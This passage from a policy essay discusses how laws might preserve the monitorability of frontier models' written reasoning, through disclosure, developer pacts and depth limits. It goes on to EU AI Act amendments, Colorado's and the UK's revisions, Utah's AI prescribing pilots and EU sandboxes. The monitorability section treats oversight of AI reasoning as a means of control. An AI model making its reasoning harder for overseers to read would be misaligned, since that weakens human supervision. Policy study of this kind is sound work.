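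Redwood Research would include unreleased models at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. Companies could then learn about a design's effects before investing heavily in it. Redwood Research also wants each company to publish how it will trade off performance against monitorability.

Requiring disclosure rules out no design, but it can discourage some by hurting a developer's reputation. In the two-developer example, suppose a developer that switches must report it and loses 3 in public trust. Switching now earns 9, compared with 10 for staying readable, if the rival stays readable, and 6 compared with 7 if the rival switches, so both stay readable. If the loss of trust is only 1, both still switch. Astra suggests the real penalty may be small. OpenAI published the decline, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway, and Davies and Bearman accept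 that reputation alone may not be enough.

### Agreements and limits on architecture

An agreement between developers would address the competitive problem more directly, since each would keep its models' reasoning readable on condition that the others did. They might agree to limit opaque serial depth to 80, twice that of the ordinary model. This would rule out some designs, such as the version that loops four times, but allow many others, including a version with three passes, which has a depth of 20 + (3 × 20) = 80.

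Such an agreement needs verification and broad membership. ByteDance has already released looped models that anyone can download, so a pact among American companies would not stop others from improving the design. Delaney and colleagues therefore consider domestic rules and international agreements as well, and recommend that governments develop ways to verify compliance now. They also want researchers to develop ways to monitor new architectures in case efforts to preserve current ones fail.

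A legal limit on architecture would bind even companies that refuse to join an agreement. It would be relatively easy to check, and it could stop a gradual drift from 4 passes to 99. Supporters can make the general case for deliberately restricting some designs, and can add that this limit would protect a means of supervision that already works. But the limit would be a design standard, so a model above it could not comply even if its developer could monitor it well by other means.

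The effect of a requirement would depend on its wording. A ban on loops would exclude the recurrent model with an effective depth of 100 but allow an ordinary model with 100 layers, although both do the same amount of hidden computation per word. A limit on depth would treat them alike. But if Pachocki's figure is right, a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra, the model whose monitorability fell. A stricter limit might have excluded Astra without solving the monitorability problem, if better pretraining was the main cause.

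A performance standard would instead set a minimum level of monitorability and let developers reach it with any architecture. It would suit the evidence better, because a looped model that proved easy to monitor could pass. The regulator could also accept probes or other access to a model's internals where they worked as well as written reasoning. Pachocki is pursuing such methods alongside chain-of-thought monitoring. But developers currently use different tests and settings, so a regulator has no common scale for setting the minimum. And if monitorability falls as models become more capable, whatever their design, the rule would eventually restrict capability more than architecture. Pachocki might accept that, since he wants "widely mandated safety bars for continued development" and expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring.

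### What current laws and bills require

The EU comes closest to a reporting duty. Companies that have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model reaches the market. According to TNW, the report must cover evaluations and safety measures and include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. TNW says this turns the position paper's request into a filing, but does not mention a minimum level of monitorability or a duty to preserve written reasoning.

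In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A company could report on monitorability under these headings, but none of them is a rule about how its models reason.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes three federal bills that would go further. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would mainly create a licensing scheme requiring approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let a federal agency require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". As the paper describes them, none of the three bills requires readable reasoning. But an agency with the powers in the SAFE AI Act might decide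 that meaningful oversight of a frontier model is impossible without readable reasoning, and so create by regulation a limit that Congress had not debated.

Some of the outside scrutiny that disclosure needs may begin sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. It is unclear whether those auditors will see raw chains of thought or architectural details.

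The EU's oversight duty may also indirectly favour readable reasoning. If an agent manages a hospital's patient queue, a nurse can interpret a change more easily when she can read why the agent made it. A provider that keeps such reasoning available might therefore find Article 14 easier to satisfy. But the article does not mention chains of thought or any other particular method, and a provider could try to meet it with a separate log of actions and reasons.

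## Can the rules be revised before a design is locked in?

A rule causes lock-in only if lawmakers correct it too late for the design it put at a disadvantage to recover. The EU and Colorado both revised their AI laws about two years after passing them, before the main duties had begun to apply. The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions after seven years of use. Lawmakers can evidently act fast, but the EU and Colorado did so before anyone could observe how the rules affected design.

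### What the EU changed in 2026

The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties on 19 November 2025. Experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the proposed delay, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. It postponed the duties by 16 months for listed systems, to December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to August 2028.

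In the preamble, legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Commission had requested the standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023, a year before the Act was final, and expected them by April 2025. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli considers the missing authorities the bigger problem, because the standards are voluntary but the Act cannot work without an enforcement body in each country.

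Most of the substantive changes affect which systems the duties cover, not what the duties require. AI in a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component", and the amendments narrow that term. Software that only speeds up a hospital scanner no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger someone. AI in machinery moves to the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law by August 2028.

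Legislators left the text of Article 14 unchanged, but the Commission has a new power to limit the article where product law gives equivalent protection. This is a faster way to lighten the requirements than amending the text, and the Commission must use the power by August 2027. Its decision takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission may not reduce the overall level of protection, so it can remove duplicate duties but cannot reduce oversight because it considers the Act too strict.

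In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". A company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. The standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, but Raposo thinks a standard that suits one may be nearly meaningless in another. For example, a requirement that staff be able to reverse any output within an hour might suit a hiring tool but would be useless for an insulin pump.

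Raposo praises one new rule for fixing a specific problem. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban leaves developers a good deal of freedom. A general image generator that could foreseeably produce such images may stay on the market if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble suggests several, including cleaning the training data and filtering the output.

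Raposo's criticism is largely right about oversight, since the amendments do not clarify what Article 14 requires of an autonomous system. But legislators had not yet seen how the article works in force, and each postponement makes them wait longer to find out.

### Colorado and the UK

Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. The state adopted the law in May 2024 and later postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. After a federal lawsuit, the state's attorney general promised not to enforce the law while the state prepared a replacement. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from the federal government and industry. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays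 it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* reports that it keeps or adds duties of transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. So even legislators who wanted a lighter law required disclosure and human review, the kinds of duty that critics expect to narrow design. The law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions, which could include advisory tools, so a lender cannot count on escaping it by having an employee approve each refusal.

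Unlike Colorado, the UK loosened a rule that companies had followed for years. After leaving the EU, it had kept Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally restricted fully automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits them if people can learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British bank no longer needs consent, a contract or a specific law before it lets a model refuse loans by itself. The stricter rules still apply to health data and other sensitive information, so the change does little for a hospital that wants a tool to rank patients.

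Article 22 had applied since 2018, so the UK offers a chance to look for lock-in. If British lenders keep an employee in every decision for years after the legal advantage of doing so has ended, habit or sunk investment may be the reason. They may also have found that employees catch costly mistakes, so a study would have to measure those mistakes too. The change is still too recent for such a study.

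### Choices that firms make before a rule applies

Critics can reply that even a quick revision may come too late, because firms choose designs when they expect a rule, before it takes effect. A manufacturer that began developing a medical product in 2024 had to plan for the AI Act's original dates. The European rheumatology team that cancelled its trial did so before the Act's high-risk duties applied, though it also had other difficulties. General Motors gave up a shuttle designed without a steering wheel two years before American regulators proposed relaxing the brake pedal rule. Changing the law later cannot by itself revive a project whose staff and money have gone elsewhere.

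How strongly a firm reacts should depend on whether it expects the rule to survive. Suppose an autonomous tool would earn a manufacturer 10 more than an advisory tool without the rule and 5 less with it, the gaps that the first firm faced in the two-design example. If p is the probability that the rule will be in force when the tool goes on sale, the autonomous tool's expected advantage is

10 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 10 − 15p.

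The manufacturer should therefore build the autonomous tool unless it thinks the rule has more than a two-thirds chance of applying. After watching Brussels and Colorado retreat, it might reasonably put the chance lower. A small company might still choose the advisory tool if it could not survive building the autonomous one and then having the rule apply.

Some of these choices are also easy to reverse. Autonomy is often a setting. For example, a manufacturer can update triage software to act alone instead of waiting for a doctor's approval. Replacing an interpretable model with an opaque one requires new training and testing. Trials to show whether autonomous use is safe take longest, so a company that never ran them would be years behind when the rule changed.

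The AI Act's transitional rule exempts existing systems until their design changes significantly, which gives firms a different reason to commit early. Selling a single unit before the cut-off date exempts later sales of the same model. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warns that the delay could therefore leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the rules. The exemption would apply equally to an opaque, autonomous hiring tool and a scorecard launched in November 2027. It could also keep outdated designs on sale after the cut-off, though probably not for long, because an unchanged model soon falls behind its competitors in this field.

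The evidence for early commitment consists mainly of individual cases like these. They make the critics' reply plausible for products with long development times, such as medical devices and vehicles, but less so for software that a company updates every month.

### How much freedom each kind of rule leaves

Lawmakers need to revise a rule less often if it allows designs they did not foresee. The table compares five kinds of rule for a tool that ranks hospital patients.

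| Kind of rule | Example | What the developer can still choose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed human approval | A nurse confirms every ranking | The model, but not who decides | May add errors once the tool outperforms the nurse |
| Required capability | Staff can stop the tool and rank patients by hand | The model and how autonomously it normally works | Does not help if nobody notices the fault |
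| Performance test | The tool misses at most 1% of urgent patients | Any design that passes | Detects only failures that occur in the test |
| Documentation | The manufacturer publishes error rates and known limits | Any design it can describe | Changes little unless someone acts on the information |
| Liability | The manufacturer pays for harm the tool causes | Any design whose risks it can afford | Fails if nobody can trace the harm or the company cannot pay |

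Prescribed approval leaves developers the least freedom and becomes outdated fastest as systems improve. A required stop function is also a design standard, but a mild one that most systems can meet. Publishing how well a frontier model can be monitored is an example of documentation. Under liability, courts can adapt to a new design without new legislation, but this may take years, and until then a developer cannot calculate what an unfamiliar design might cost it.

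Performance tests seem best at keeping design options open, but a test of ordinary size can miss rare failures. If a tool seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial of 500 patients has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including no such case. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 patients, or about 30,000 if the tool harmed one patient in 10,000.

A larger trial cannot reveal failures that could not have happened during it. A triage tool might pass every test and then misjudge patients with a new infection whose early signs resemble a cold. Staff can still use a stop function, provided they see the patients getting worse.

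Herbosch, a legal scholar, argued in 2026 for narrow procedural safeguards, which prescribe what the people around a system must do at particular points. A hospital might have to tell patients that software ranked them, keep a record of the ranking, and have a nurse reconsider it on request. It could follow these steps whether the tool used a points card or a neural network, and whether it advised or decided, so the safeguards would have little effect on design. But they do little for patients too ill to ask for a review. They would also be hard to apply to an agent whose thousands of small actions never add up to one decision that a patient could contest.

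### Rules that loosen with evidence: Utah's prescribing pilots

A regulator can also write a rule that includes the conditions for loosening it. Utah's AI office, created in 2024, can work with a licensing agency to temporarily waive a state rule for one company. In autumn 2026, the state let Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults, without a visit to a doctor (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

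In the Utah pilot, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the second-stage reviews take place daily and that the pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The later stages matter to the company because a physician's check could cost more than a month's subscription. If a physician's time costs $3 a minute, a two-minute check costs $6.

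The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages of such pilots somewhat differently. In this version, two independent physicians must approve each early prescription. The company can apply to move on only after physicians have agreed with the AI in at least 95% of hundreds of cases and the system has never missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy or severe acne that requires it to block the prescription or refer the patient to a person. The office writes that pilots progress "on evidence, not on schedule". After a severe adverse event, the company must notify the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

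Whether an AI meets the acne pilot's 95% threshold, and so may act alone, could depend on how agreement is measured. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that during the first five months, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When a second physician looked at the disputed cases, at least one of the two approved in 97%. Doctronic would fail the acne pilot's threshold on the first figure and pass on the second. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

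Agreement does not prove that a prescription was right, and neither pilot is large enough to rule out rare harm. If one prescription in 1,000 were wrong, a later audit of 10% of prescriptions would include, on average, one error for every 10,000 prescriptions issued. Such weak evidence may be enough for acne cream, where serious harm is unlikely and patients can stop the treatment. The office demands more evidence as the possible harm becomes more serious and harder to undo, so a hospital triage tool would need evidence from far more than 500 patients. The office's pilots have so far excluded emergency care.

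Utah has also tightened its conditions during the pilot. Under the original plan for Doctronic, physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, as the health law professor Michelle Mello described in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance, and it has removed two drugs from the list. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it started, called for its immediate suspension. The AI office kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board.

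The pilots make lock-in less likely because people can gain experience with autonomous tools while the general rule remains in force. But they also restrict design in other ways. Nolla's system can choose only from preapproved treatments, so an AI that devised its own treatment plans could not take part. The office expects similar fixed limits in any future proposal for new prescriptions. A licensed physician also remains the official prescriber even when the AI acts alone, so she may have to answer for a prescription she never saw.

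A successful pilot does not change the law for anyone else. Each agreement covers one company for up to 12 months, and the state may extend it twice. When the agreement ends, the old rule applies again unless the legislature or the responsible agency changes it. The office reports its findings to the legislature every year, and legislators can use them to revise the law but don't have to.

Federal law adds another uncertainty. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene in the refill programme. A company that relies on the FDA not intervening could lose its market if the agency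 changed its mind.

### Regulatory sandboxes in the EU

The AI Act has its own scheme for supervised trials, called the regulatory sandbox. Under the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company can develop and test an innovative system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The company and the authority agree on a plan, which may include tests in real-world conditions. Every member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. The EU's AI Office may open another for certain systems it supervises itself, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Smaller companies would get priority in that sandbox.

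The amendments also extend the Act's procedure for real-world testing outside a sandbox. Until 2026 it covered only the uses listed in Annex III. It now also covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so a manufacturer could use the procedure to gather evidence on an autonomous device before selling it. Other EU law on such tests still applies, including the medical device rules whose paperwork discouraged the rheumatology team.

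A European sandbox offers a company less than Utah's scheme, which can suspend the rule that blocks a product. A company that leaves an EU sandbox with an autonomous triage tool must still satisfy Article 14. The authorities have to take the sandbox's report into account, and good results might help persuade them that light supervision is "commensurate" with the tool's risk. But the Act sets no agreement rate or error rate that would entitle the company to reduce oversight.

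Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer for the sandbox. A participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines but remains liable for any harm, and it gets no tax relief or similar reward for accepting close scrutiny. Raposo also finds it unclear which authority is in charge when a product falls under several laws, and how the sandbox rules on reusing personal data fit with the GDPR.

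Europe has little experience against which to test these doubts. Spain's early pilot scheme with companies led to the official guide that usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses. Without trials that compare different levels of oversight, companies in a sandbox could learn to build the arrangement officials already prefer.
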